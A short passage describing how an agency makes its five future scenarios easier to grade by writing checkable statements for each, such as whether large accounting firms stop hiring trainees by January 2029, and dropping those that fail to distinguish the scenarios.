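The agency can make its own scenarios easier to grade. For each scenario, it writes four statements that someone could check by January 2029, such as "at least three of the ten largest local accounting firms have stopped hiring trainees". It then records how likely each statement is in each of the five scenarios and replaces any that are about equally likely in all of them, because the results wouldn't help the board tell the scenarios apart. Finally, it gives the list to the national audit office,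 which will do the grading.
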